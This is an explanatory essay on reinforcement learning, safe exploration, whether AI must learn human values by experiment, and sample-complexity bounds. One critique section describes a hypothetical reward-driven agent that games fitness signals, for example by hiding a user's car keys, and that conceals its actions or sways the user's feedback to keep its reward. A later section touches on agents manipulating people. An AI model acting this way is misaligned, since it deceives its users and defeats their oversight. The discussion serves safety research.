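# Must a general-purpose AI learn human values by experiment, and what does learning from scratch cost?

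## Background: agents that learn by acting

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can learn what to do by trying actions and seeing what follows. Researchers call the system an agent. Its environment is everything it acts on and observes, including people. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets back a new observation and a reward, which is a number that scores the outcome. The agent finds out how well its own action turned out, but learns nothing directly about the actions it didn't take. In supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, a teacher instead gives the correct answer for every example.

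A policy is the rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each situation. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees follows a very simple one. Learning means changing the policy so that the total reward over time grows, and the horizon is the number of steps that count toward that total. In a board game the horizon is the end of the game. A robot in a hospital may work for years with no natural end, and researchers then usually discount later rewards by a factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

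r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now, and the weights on all steps add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Researchers therefore treat 1/(1 − γ) as a rough horizon.

### Repeated choices and choices with consequences

The simplest problem of this kind is the bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The agent repeatedly chooses among the same few levers, each of which pays out at random around a fixed average that the agent does not know. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes a version in which the agent has a fixed number of pulls, h, and may pull any lever on any turn. A pull changes what the agent knows but not how the levers pay out. A doctor who chooses between two treatments for a series of patients faces a bandit problem if treating one patient does not affect the next.

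Most actions change what comes next, and researchers model these with a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (2026) gives the usual four-part definition: a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a reward function that scores each move between states, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. A bandit is the special case with a single state.

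A small example shows what the extra states do. A diner goes to the same restaurant for ten evenings, and each evening he is either welcome or barred. Paying for dinner scores 1 and keeps him welcome. Leaving without paying scores 2, but half the time the owner notices and bars him for good, and every evening after that scores 0. Leaving without paying scores more on a single evening, but doing it every time averages a little under 4 over the ten evenings, compared with 10 for always paying, because the diner can expect only about two dinners before he is barred.

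The best policy of all is to pay nine times and slip out on the tenth evening, for a total of 11. That is the right answer for these numbers and bad conduct all the same, since the reward leaves out the owner. A value, in the ordinary sense of the word, is something that people hold to be good or important, and a designer who writes down a reward may capture it badly or miss it entirely. (Reinforcement learning researchers also use "value" as a technical term for expected future reward, which invites confusion.)

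The definition also assumes that the agent can see which state it is in. Often the agent has to infer the state from noisy or incomplete observations, which makes the problem a *partially observable* Markov decision process. Algorithms for such problems tend to need a lot of computation, and *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025) gives this as a reason theorists fall back on the bandit, the simplest setting that keeps the main difficulty. An agent that works among people nearly always faces a partially observable problem, because it cannot observe most of what they expect or would resent.

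### Exploring and exploiting

The main difficulty for an agent that learns by acting is choosing between exploiting, which means taking the action that looks best given what it knows, and exploring, which means acting to gain information. *Decision-Making in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates this with the choice between returning to a favorite restaurant and trying a new one.

Suppose the diner knows from long experience that the favorite serves a good meal 60% of the time. The new place is equally likely to be excellent (80% good meals) or poor (30%), so on average he can expect 55%. Whether exploration is sensible depends heavily on the horizon, which here is the number of dinners he has left. He should eat at the favorite tonight if he moves away tomorrow, but try the new place if he has 100 dinners left. Ten trial dinners there would lose him about half a good meal on average,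 and ten are usually enough to tell whether the place is excellent or poor. If it is excellent, he gains a fifth of a good meal on each of the remaining 90 dinners, or 18 in all. The chance of that is one half, so the trial is worth about 9 good meals, or a little less, since he will sometimes misjudge the place. With 15 dinners left or fewer, the same trial is no longer worthwhile.

A diner who never explores compares 60 with 55 every evening and always goes to his favorite. There is an even chance that the other restaurant is better, but he can only find out by eating there, and more dinners at his favorite won't help.

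Bad luck can have the same effect on an agent that starts with no prior beliefs. A standard textbook demonstration uses 2,000 randomly drawn bandit problems with ten levers each, and an agent that always pulls the lever with the best average payout so far. After 1,000 pulls, the agent had found the best lever in only about a third of the problems. In the others, the first payouts from the best lever were low and the agent never went back to it. The usual simple remedy is the *epsilon-greedy* rule, under which the agent pulls a random lever with some small probability. At a probability of 10%, the agent usually found the best lever, but it could never pull it more than 91% of the time because it kept making random pulls even when it had nothing left to learn from them.

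A diner who tries new dishes out of curiosity eats the few bad meals himself, but when a doctor tries out a treatment or an agent explores in somebody's home, any harm falls on the patients or the household.

### Where the information can come from

An agent can get information from recorded data, a simulation, people's answers, or its own actions in a live environment, meaning one where those actions have real effects.

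Recorded data includes logs, books, films of people at work, and demonstrations by experts. Learning from it is now a standard part of the field, and Bista's textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this "offline" learning as one of the main families of methods. But a recording contains only what people did in the circumstances they were in. Suppose people go to a new restaurant only when their favorite is full. All the reviews of the new restaurant then come from the busiest nights in town, and its service looks slow. A reader cannot easily tell from the reviews whether the kitchen or the crowd is to blame. A diner who picks his evenings by tossing a coin can separate the two, because he also sees the restaurant on quieter nights. Experimenting, which means intervening and seeing what follows, has this advantage over watching.

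An agent can intervene any number of times in a simulation. A simulated drone can crash ten thousand times at no cost beyond the electricity. But the agent learns how the simulator responds, which is useful only to the extent that the programmers knew how the world responds. They know a good deal about how drones fly, but much less about how a family will react when a household robot moves a dead grandmother's chair. If they did know, they could tell the robot directly instead of having it learn from a simulation.

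An agent can learn some human values by asking people instead of experimenting. A person can judge an action that nobody has taken yet, and the agent can wait for the answer before acting. But answering takes time and attention, people are sometimes wrong about what they would mind, and the agent has to notice that there is something to ask about.

Acting in a live environment shows the agent how that environment really responds, including in ways nobody predicted. It is also the only source that puts third parties at risk while the agent is still learning. The other three sources can also lead to harm. A policy learned from a poor recording or a crude simulator can do damage once somebody uses it, and people may have run risks to make the recording. But with these sources, someone can inspect the policy before anyone uses it, whereas live exploration can cause harm before anyone knows what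 the agent has learned.

### The question and where it came from

An AI that is meant to work anywhere will meet values and practices that its designers never listed. (A practice is a way of doing things that a group shares and expects of its members, often one of several that would have worked.) The AI may have to discover some of these itself. It then matters whether it needs to experiment in a live environment or can learn from recordings, simulations and questions. It also matters how many experiments it needs and how dangerous each one is, since the total risk depends on both. If each experiment carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm, ten experiments carry little risk, but a million would lead to about ten serious harms on average.

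The two main measures in reinforcement learning theory are sample complexity, roughly the number of interactions an agent needs before its decisions are good enough, and regret, the reward it loses while learning compared with a better policy. Neither reveals much about harm. A count of poor decisions gives the same weight to one that wastes a minute and one that starts a fire. Regret accounts for the size of the loss, but it reflects the fire's damage only as far as the designer included that damage in the reward.

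*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) put the danger on the agenda of AI safety research. It listed five practical problems related to accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behavior that arises from poor design. One was safe exploration, which the paper described as making sure that exploratory actions do not lead to "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". The paper's running example was an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

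The definition permits some harm if the knowledge gained is worth more, but it doesn't specify whether the robot's owner or the person standing next to the outlet makes that judgment. Researchers can instead set a fixed limit on harm. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) cites papers from 2020 and 2025 on *constrained* Markov decision processes, in which the agent pursues reward while keeping some measure of cost below a limit.

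Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration among the problems that can arise even when the designer has specified the correct objective, because the agent may have too little information about what its actions do. They observed that two well-known exploration methods, epsilon-greedy and R-max, have no mechanism for avoiding danger. Epsilon-greedy picks exploratory actions at random, while an agent using R-max assumes that whatever it has not yet tried will turn out well. They thought more sophisticated methods might be worse, since an agent that consistently follows a bad plan can get into more trouble than one that acts at random.

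Engineers often deal with the problem by hand-coding safeguards, such as programming a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, overriding its learned policy. Amodei and colleagues accepted that this works where only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. They doubted that it would work for an agent that runs a power grid, where the list of possible failures is very long. The argument looks at least as strong for an agent that has to fit in with people's customs, because the possible failures are also numerous there and differ from place to place.

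Several of the remedies proposed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" replace real-world trials with other sources of information, much as a person can learn about tigers by buying a book instead of a tiger. An agent can start from expert demonstrations, do its risky learning in a simulator, or check doubtful actions with a person. According to the paper, some exploration in the real world will still "probably always" be necessary, because simulators cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. People cannot check everything either, since an agent may explore too often or too fast for them to keep up.

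Research on harm during learning began before the paper, which described safe exploration as arguably the most studied of its five problems. A comprehensive survey of safe reinforcement learning had appeared in 2015. Before 2016 the problem seems to have concerned mainly specialists in learning and control, and the paper listed it among concerns about AI in general. By January 2017, *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), the Future of Life Institute's map of research topics for a conference on beneficial AI, had a separate section on safe exploration.

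The dangers in the 2016 discussion of exploration are mostly physical, such as crashes and electric shocks, and an observer can recognize them as harm without knowing anything about local customs. But an agent that is still learning what people value may offend someone and record the experiment as a success, because it has not yet learned which acts are harmful.

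## Does adapting to human values and practices require experiments?

An agent would not make that mistake if its designers could tell it beforehand what people resent. The argument for experimenting begins with the claim that they can't:

1. Nobody can write down beforehand all the values and practices that matter.
2. Values and practices differ between groups, and they change.
3. Recorded data leave some questions about them open, and the agent's best action depends on the answers.
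4. Only intervening settles those questions.

Conclusion: an AI that is meant to work anywhere must experiment.

Anyone who says an AI must learn human values by experiment also assumes that it needs to know them. A household robot that doesn't know whether the family would mind it moving a chair can often leave the chair where it is, and then not knowing does no harm.

### Practices that reasoning cannot supply

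Two people walking toward each other in a narrow hospital corridor pass easily if both keep right or both keep left, and otherwise they bump into each other. Both arrangements work equally well, so a robot that knew everything about human anatomy and about how much people dislike collisions would still have to guess which side people in this hospital keep to. It would also have to guess whether guests take off their shoes, and whether an empty plate is a compliment to the cook or a request for more food.

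A designer who knows the hospital can write down which side people keep to, but the designers of a system meant to work anywhere can't rely on such local knowledge. If they write "do as the people around you do", the system still has to find out what those people do. Their list of rules can be long, but it will be incomplete. It can include rules against injuring people or burning down their homes, which are much the same everywhere. Most of what remains for the system to learn is less serious, but some of it is serious and hard for an outsider to spot, such as a sacred stone that looks like any other.

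Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested agents that lack such facts in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, earning the team 20 points per soup. The researchers trained one agent by self-play, practicing only with copies of itself, and another in a population of three agents that practiced with one another. For comparison, they trained an agent with an imitation of a human player built from recorded games between people.

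The agents trained without human players, real or imitated, did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a new imitation human, which the researchers had made from a separate set of recordings. The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with an imitation human scored higher than both other types in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two.

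The result with real people is weaker than the one with imitations, and it depends partly on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues discarded 41 games. In some the person did nothing, and in many the person mainly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to find out where it would fail. When they put the uncooperative games back, the lead over the self-play agent narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06), while the lead over the population-trained agent remained significant.

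Self-play failed here even though it had already produced programs that beat human experts at Go. In a competitive game like Go, a human's mistake helps the agent. In the paper's example, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts the agent, so an agent that counts on a perfect partner may expect 8 points and get 1. An agent trained only with itself also picks up habits that nobody else shares. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the researchers noticed that self-play agents usually expected everyone to go around in the same direction. People had no such preference, and the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way.

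Self-play is experimentation on a very large scale. Each agent in the population took between 5 and 11 million steps per kitchen, but it could not learn which way people walk around a ring because no people took part. The recordings of people that improved the results came to only about 18,000 steps per kitchen, or some 16 games. The study therefore supports the claim that an agent needs facts about its particular partners, but not the claim that it has to experiment to get them, since the useful facts here came from watching.

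Later researchers trained agents without human recordings, using partners that follow many different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the best agent scored above 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). A single convention learned by self-play worked well in half of the situations where conventions mattered, and the agent needed the other conventions for the rest. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. It reports that, in a study with 73 participants, its agents played better with people than agents trained by earlier methods. In 100 new computer-generated kitchens, the methods that trained in only one kitchen failed.

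Such an agent starts with a set of conventions and has to work out which of them its partner follows. A few moves may be enough, but only if the set includes the right convention. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and makes tomato soup, which takes more moves for the same reward. An agent trained with partners who made onion soup in different ways, but who all cared only about points, spoiled the player's tomato soup. Training on human data does not guarantee flexibility either. According to *OvercookedV2* (2025), even the agents that Carroll and colleagues trained with a human model could stall in the simplest kitchen when a person left plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion.

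Whether an agent experiments when it adapts to a partner during play depends partly on how "experiment" is defined. The agent acts and sees what follows, but it would have carried the onion to the pot anyway, and it learns about the partner as a by-product. That kind of learning is much less worrying than when an agent acts *in order to* find something out and would otherwise have done something safer.

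The claim that practices differ and change is hard to dispute, and it means that an agent has to keep learning a community's practices. But a change in practice is usually easy to see, since people follow their practices in front of one another. If everyone in the hospital starts keeping left, a robot that watches the corridor will notice without having to bump into anyone.

### Questions that recordings leave open

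In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut imagines a robot that has learned to make coffee on a counter holding only mugs and ingredients, and then encounters a vase there. Breaking the vase could be bad, good or neutral, and the robot's training is consistent with all three. More training of the same kind wouldn't help, because none of it would include a vase. The designers could add vases to the training, but Plaut argues that they cannot cover every object and situation, including some that do not yet exist.

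The same ambiguity has caused real agents to fail. Plaut describes a video game in which an agent had to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. By the end of training, the agent got the coin about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall.

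An open question matters only if the answer would change what the agent should do. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for the time it takes to go around the vase, and 100 points for breaking something a person values. Then it should go around whenever it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that somebody values the vase, and it doesn't have to find out whether anyone does. The question becomes pressing only if the vase blocks the coffee machine, and the robot must either touch it or make no coffee.

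Even then, breaking the vase would be a foolish way to learn. Plaut uses the example to argue that an agent should notice when it is in unfamiliar territory, ask for help, and act cautiously until help arrives. The example supports the claim that recordings leave questions open, but it also shows a case in which asking is plainly better than trying. The robot in the example also has no general knowledge of vases, whereas one that had read a few novels would have learned that people don't want them broken.

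### Behavior that fits any values at all

Recorded behavior has a deeper limit, which would remain even if the recordings covered every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a machine that observes a person and tries to work out what the person wants. What people do depends on what they want and on how well they pursue it, and the machine observes neither directly. The paper represents a person's wants as a reward function R. A "planner" p turns any reward function into a policy π, so that

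p(R) = π.

The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and errors. The machine knows π and has to recover R.

A man who eats at the same restaurant every Friday may love the food and choose sensibly, hate it and perversely pick what he likes least, or not care and go out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this ambiguity is general. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. They prove this in one line by choosing a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is.

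The machine in this theorem already has a full description of what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add no information. The paper also shows that, whatever policy the machine adopts, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret any policy could have under any reward function. If the machine treats all reward functions as possible, it can't rule out that reward function.

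Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help, even though the perverse diner sounds contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. The program for the perverse diner is the program for the sensible diner with two minus signs added. A program for the man of pure habit may be shorter than either, because it only needs to list what he does. This argument is less rigorous than the theorem, since program length depends on the programming language, and the paper relies on an informal idea of which languages are reasonable.

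*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows how much a machine can learn about a person's rewards by experimenting under favorable conditions. In the paper's model, the learner chooses the environments in which it observes the person, much as a psychologist rearranges a maze for a mouse. If the learner can choose freely, a small number of experiments reveals as much about the person's reward function as behavior ever can. The scale and zero point remain unknown, but they don't affect anyone's choices. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

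A simple case shows why a few experiments can be enough. Suppose a diner's favorite dish has value 1, his least favorite has value 0, and a third dish has an unknown value *m*. He chooses between the third dish and a gamble that yields his favorite with probability *q* and his least favorite otherwise. If he is rational, he takes the gamble when *q* is larger than *m*. If *q* starts at one half and then moves to the midpoint of the remaining range after each choice, each answer halves the range in which *m* can lie. Ten choices are enough to determine *m* to within a thousandth. Watching him order his favorite every week would not reveal this value.

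But Amin and Singh assume that the person always chooses optimally. The perverse diner wants the opposite of what the rational diner wants and always picks the option he likes less, so he takes exactly the same gambles, and no choice of menu would reveal which one he is. Asking him doesn't help in principle either, because answering is also behavior, and a sufficiently perverse man would say the opposite of what he wants. The theorem applies equally to watching, asking and experimenting, so it gives no reason to prefer experiments.

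A machine avoids this difficulty by starting with assumptions about how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and say that no observation can supply them. People evidently have some, since they often agree on when somebody is being irrational. Errors may even be useful if the learner models them correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that a short-sighted person's behavior can then reveal more about what the person wants than a rational person's does, because it can vary more with those wants. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) posits that anyone who knows how a person behaves and errs can deduce the person's preferences, which is too strong as a general rule. The man who goes to the restaurant out of pure habit would go whatever he preferred, so knowing about the habit does not reveal his preferences.

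The difficulty concerns values much more than practices. To keep to the correct side of a corridor, a robot only has to know what people do. But when it can't just copy people, for instance because they are making a mistake or because nobody has faced the situation before, it also needs to know what they want.

### Whether only trying will do

Science provides the best support for the claim that some questions can be settled only by intervening. Nobody can find out by reasoning alone how strong a new alloy is. A cleverer researcher may need fewer tests because she chooses better ones, but she still needs some.

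Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI as a whole now depends on learning of this kind. They think that agents will soon have little left to learn from human data in mathematics, coding and science, and will have to learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Their leading example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs that human mathematicians had created over many years, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. They write that an agent trained only on human thought would become an echo chamber, and that five thousand years ago such an agent would have explained physical events by spirits.

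Silver and Sutton extend the argument to rewards. Today's language models often learn from people who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and an agent that relies on it can't discover anything its judges fail to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of acting on the answer. For example, a person who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

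The cake is a good example of something people may not know until they try it. The argument from physics applies less well to human practices. An agent that only repeats human opinion about physics will repeat human errors, because physical laws hold whatever anyone believes. But a custom consists largely of what people do and expect of one another. If everyone in a village believes that guests should bring a gift, guests who don't bring one will disappoint their hosts, so an agent could learn the village's manners very well from the villagers' opinions alone.

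Silver and Sutton also expect trial and error to correct an agent's goals. In their example, a user asks for help with fitness, and the system builds a reward from signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's reported satisfaction then adjusts how the system combines those signals. They argue that if an agent began to turn everything into paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it had used up the Earth's resources. They concede that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

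Critics reply that the correction comes too late in the cases that matter most. A determined agent could improve steps, sleep and heart rate in ways the user would hate, such as hiding the car keys to make the user walk more. Choosing a different mixture of these signals doesn't help if every mixture has the same flaw. Feedback can stop the agent from hiding the keys after the first morning, and it works well as long as the agent's mistakes are visible and small. But an agent that plans well enough will foresee that the user's displeasure will change its reward, which gives it a reason to hide what it does or influence the user's report. If it does, the user's satisfaction score goes up while the user's life gets worse.

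Neither side has tested its claims on the kind of agent that Silver and Sutton describe, but the critics have the stronger argument about learning values. Trial and error can improve an agent's estimate of what people want only if the agent already treats their reactions as evidence of what they want, rather than simply as a number to raise.

The two main alternatives to experiment are asking people and reading. Asking works whenever somebody knows the answer and is willing to give it, which covers most questions about vases, shoes and bedrooms. Reading takes even less effort. People have written a great deal about how to behave, in etiquette books, court judgments, novels and complaints about neighbors. They have written less about what seems too obvious to mention, and almost nothing about the habits of any particular family.

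Large language models learn from huge amounts of such text, and researchers disagree about whether these models already know human values well enough. A model can say that most people would be upset if a robot moved a dead grandmother's chair, without ever having moved one. If models can typically make such judgments, most of the experiments that a learner without prior knowledge would need are unnecessary. But a sensible answer about families in general does not show what a particular family wants, and a model that answers familiar questions well may still answer strange ones poorly.

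The two sides can agree on all of this and still disagree about safety, because knowing what people value is different from acting on it. A con artist, for example, knows what his victims value. A language model that has learned to continue human text tends to produce the considerate things that people write, so its knowledge of human values and its behavior both come from that text. An agent that learns mainly from rewards lacks this link between knowledge and behavior. It can learn that people stand in line and get angry at anyone who pushes in, and it will use both facts for whatever its reward favors. More experiments would help it predict their anger more accurately but would not give it a reason to be considerate.

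### Why people are harder to test than levers

An agent can pull a bandit's lever without changing the lever. Experiments on human practices are rarely so clean.

In a standard illustration from decision theory, a security guard tests whether his job is worth doing by staying home on one randomly chosen night in a hundred. Thieves who study the building find him there nearly every night and leave it alone. After a year he has taken three or four nights off, nothing has gone missing, and he concludes that his presence makes no difference. He then stays home for good, and the thieves notice and empty the building. His trials measured the effect of a single unexpected absence, but he needed to know what would happen if he stopped coming to work altogether.

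The effects of a practice often depend on how other people adjust to it, so a single trial can mislead. A robot that enters a bedroom without knocking once may get no reaction, because the family assumes it was a mistake. If it never knocks, people will start locking their doors. A single trial can also make a practice look worse than it is. A lone driver who tries the left side of the road in a country that drives on the right will find it dangerous, even though driving on the left is safe in countries where everyone does it. To test a practice properly, an agent has to keep it up until other people have noticed and adjusted, which makes the experiment longer and exposes more people to it.

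People also change because somebody is testing them. The players in the cooking game learned their partner's habits as they played. In the most cramped kitchen, the agents trained without human data kept trying to deliver soup by one particular route, even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to keep clear of it. An agent that judged by the score alone could conclude that its route suited everybody. Likewise, if a robot moves the grandmother's chair every day to see whether the family objects, they may stop objecting, either because they no longer mind or because they have given up. In neither case has the robot learned what they wanted before it started. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest describing the worst cases as possible manipulation, where an agent pushes people into situations in which they act very badly by the standard of their own reward function.

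Finally, an agent may do something that matters to people and get no sign of how it turned out. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, studies agents that never receive their reward as a signal and can estimate it only by experiment, which may be costly. One of her examples is a woman in Dominica who gives money to protect people in Africa from malaria and never sees whether it saved anyone.

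In the extreme case, no experiment helps. Suppose one button always leads to an outcome worth 1 and another to an outcome worth 0, but everything the agent can observe stays the same whichever it presses. The agent can't learn which button is which, even though nothing in this example is dangerous or irreversible, so it can expect half a point per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a first step worth half a point, its expected total is 50 points, compared with 99.5 for an agent that knows the right button from the start.

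Kosoy therefore considers only rewards that depend on something observable, at least in principle. She proves that for any such reward, some experiment eventually ends and gives a result that is correct on average. Some of these experiments do little harm. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can see which balls are gold, but it may have to weigh them to find out which metal is heavier. Other experiments are destructive. In another example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips works the levers of a closed box. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this sets the tools in the box moving wildly and ruins whatever they have made.

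In human relationships, trying to find out the truth can do damage. A mother who wants to know whether her daughter trusts her could read the daughter's diary, but she will lose that trust if her daughter finds out. When polite guests say that dinner was delicious, a host who presses them for the truth spoils the evening.

The best proven guarantees for this kind of learning also require more time. Kosoy derives an upper bound on regret for a simplified setting in which the agent can see the state of the world but not its reward. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on average loss per step is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of steps, compared with the square root when the agent perceives its reward. Guaranteeing an average loss of a hundredth of a point per step would therefore take about 1,000,000 steps instead of 10,000. These figures come from upper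 bounds, so a better method might close the gap. The bound is also of no use where a mistake can do permanent damage.

### What survives of the argument

An AI meant to work anywhere needs facts about the people around it that it can't work out by reasoning. It can get most of them by watching, reading and asking, or in the ordinary course of its work. It has to experiment only when it can't do without an answer and nobody is able and willing to give it one.

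Some questions about human values will require experiments, because a new kind of machine puts people in situations nobody has been in before. A family can tell a robot whether it may come into the bedrooms, but they can't say with much confidence how they will feel after a year with a robot that remembers every quarrel. There is no record to consult until some family has lived with one. But the family can run that trial themselves, by agreeing to a month and sending the robot back if they don't like it. So although some experiments are unavoidable, it doesn't follow that the AI should choose them. An AI with no prior assumptions about how people err also could not interpret the results.

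## How many interactions until decisions are good enough

A family may be able to decide whether they like a robot after a month with it, but an agent that must choose among many policies, or ways of behaving, needs more trials. The number depends on how good the chosen policy must be and how sure the agent must be of that. When outcomes vary by chance, no finite number of trials can make the agent certain that it has found the best policy, so theorists ask for one that is probably close to the best.

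### What counts as good enough

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) gives the usual definition. An algorithm is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, if it has a probability of at least 1 − δ of producing a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best. The designer picks ε and δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the agent has at least a 95% chance of ending up with a policy whose expected reward is no more than 0.1 below the best. Otherwise, the guarantee sets no limit on how bad the policy can be.

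Sample complexity is the number of interactions an agent needs to meet this standard. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to count it for tasks divided into episodes, which are runs of H steps after which the task restarts.

One way to count the interactions an agent needs is to let it experiment until it is ready to stop and hand over a policy, and count the episodes up to that point. The count doesn't depend on how badly the agent acted in the meantime, so this method suits a simulator better than a hospital ward. The other way is to let the agent act forever and count the episodes in which its policy was more than ε worse than the best one. (In tasks without episodes, researchers count bad steps instead.) An agent may act well for a year and then experiment with a bad policy, and that episode counts the same as a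 bad one on its first day.

Regret adds up the losses instead of counting bad episodes. If Δₖ is the amount by which the agent's policy in episode k falls short of the best policy, then after T episodes

regret = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T.

Suppose one agent loses 10 points in each of ten episodes and nothing in the next 990, while another loses 0.1 points in every one of 1,000 episodes. Both have a regret of 100. If an episode counts as bad when the agent loses more than ε = 0.5 points, the first agent has ten bad episodes and the second has none.

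Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, point out that regret can't distinguish a few severe complications from many minor side effects, as a doctor would want to. Even an agent with the best possible regret bound may keep giving some patients the worst treatment forever, as long as it does so more and more rarely. Counting only the episodes in which the agent is more than ε worse than the best policy has a different weakness. An agent can be ε/2 worse in every episode and still meet the standard, and many algorithms stop learning once they are within ε.

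Dann and colleagues also prove that no agent can guarantee both low expected regret and a finite number of bad episodes, even when it only has to choose between two options. Suppose a doctor has two treatments, and one has done worse so far. It may still be the better treatment and have had a run of bad luck. If she gives it up for good, there is a small chance that every later patient will get the worse treatment, so her expected regret grows in proportion to the number of patients. To avoid this whatever the treatments are like, she has to keep returning forever to the one that looks worse, at longer and longer intervals. An agent that must keep its expected regret low in every case therefore never stops experimenting.

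The conflict disappears if the agent is allowed to fail with a small probability δ. Dann and colleagues propose a stricter standard, *Uniform-PAC*, that allows such failure and limits the number of bad episodes for every ε at once. An agent that meets this standard will, with probability at least 1 − δ, converge to the best policy and have low regret.

### Ten ways to wake a patient

The calculation is simplest for a bandit problem, where a choice has no effect on later ones. Suppose a hospital robot knows ten ways of waking patients, and each patient rates the experience from 0 to 1. Ratings of each method vary from patient to patient, and the robot doesn't know their average. It has to find, with 95% confidence, a method whose average rating is within 0.1 of the best.

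The robot can try each way n times and pick the one with the highest average rating. It will go wrong only if some of the averages are misleading, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often that happens. For n independent ratings between 0 and 1, the chance that their average is off by t or more is at most

2·exp(−2nt²).

Errors of up to ε/2 do no harm. At worst, the robot overrates a poor option by ε/2 and underrates the best one by ε/2, so the option it picks is no more than ε worse than the best. Setting t = ε/2 gives a chance of at most 2·exp(−nε²/2) that any one average is further off than that. With K options, the chance that at least one of the averages is too far off is at most K times as large. The robot therefore needs

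2K·exp(−nε²/2) ≤ δ,

and solving for n gives

n ≥ (2/ε²)·ln(2K/δ).

For K = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,200 patients for each way of waking them, or 12,000 in all. The robot wakes about 10,800 of them in one of the nine ways it will not use afterwards.

Doubling the precision, by halving ε to 0.05, quadruples the number of patients needed per option to about 4,800. Chance errors partly cancel out in an average, but the typical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of ratings, so halving it takes four times as many ratings. Extra confidence requires far fewer additional patients, because δ appears only inside the logarithm. Cutting the risk of failure from 5% to 0.5% raises the number from about 1,200 to 1,660.

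Trying every option equally often takes more trials than necessary. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a total number of trials proportional to (K/ε²)·ln(1/δ) is enough, so the average number of trials per option need not grow with the number of options. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, proved a matching lower bound, so in general no method can improve on this total by more than a constant factor.

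Constant factors can be large, though. *An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm* (2020) reports an experiment in which Median Elimination, the method of Even-Dar and colleagues, took more than nine billion trials. The naive method needed fewer, even though its formula for the number of trials looks worse. A newer method needed about a hundredth as many as Median Elimination.

### When each choice changes the next one

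A robot's working day in a ward is closer to a Markov decision process than to a bandit. Suppose there are S situations and A actions, and each of the H steps in an episode earns between 0 and 1 point, so that a whole episode earns at most H. The number of episodes the agent needs in the hardest cases is then about

SAH³/ε².

Domingues and colleagues prove the lower bound with an artificial example that also shows where each factor comes from. The agent starts in a waiting room and decides when to leave. It then follows a branching corridor to one of many doors and picks an action there. This takes it to either a good room, where it later collects a point per step until the episode ends, or a bad room, where it gets nothing. The two rooms are equally likely unless the agent chooses one particular combination of moment, door and action, which makes the good room slightly more likely.

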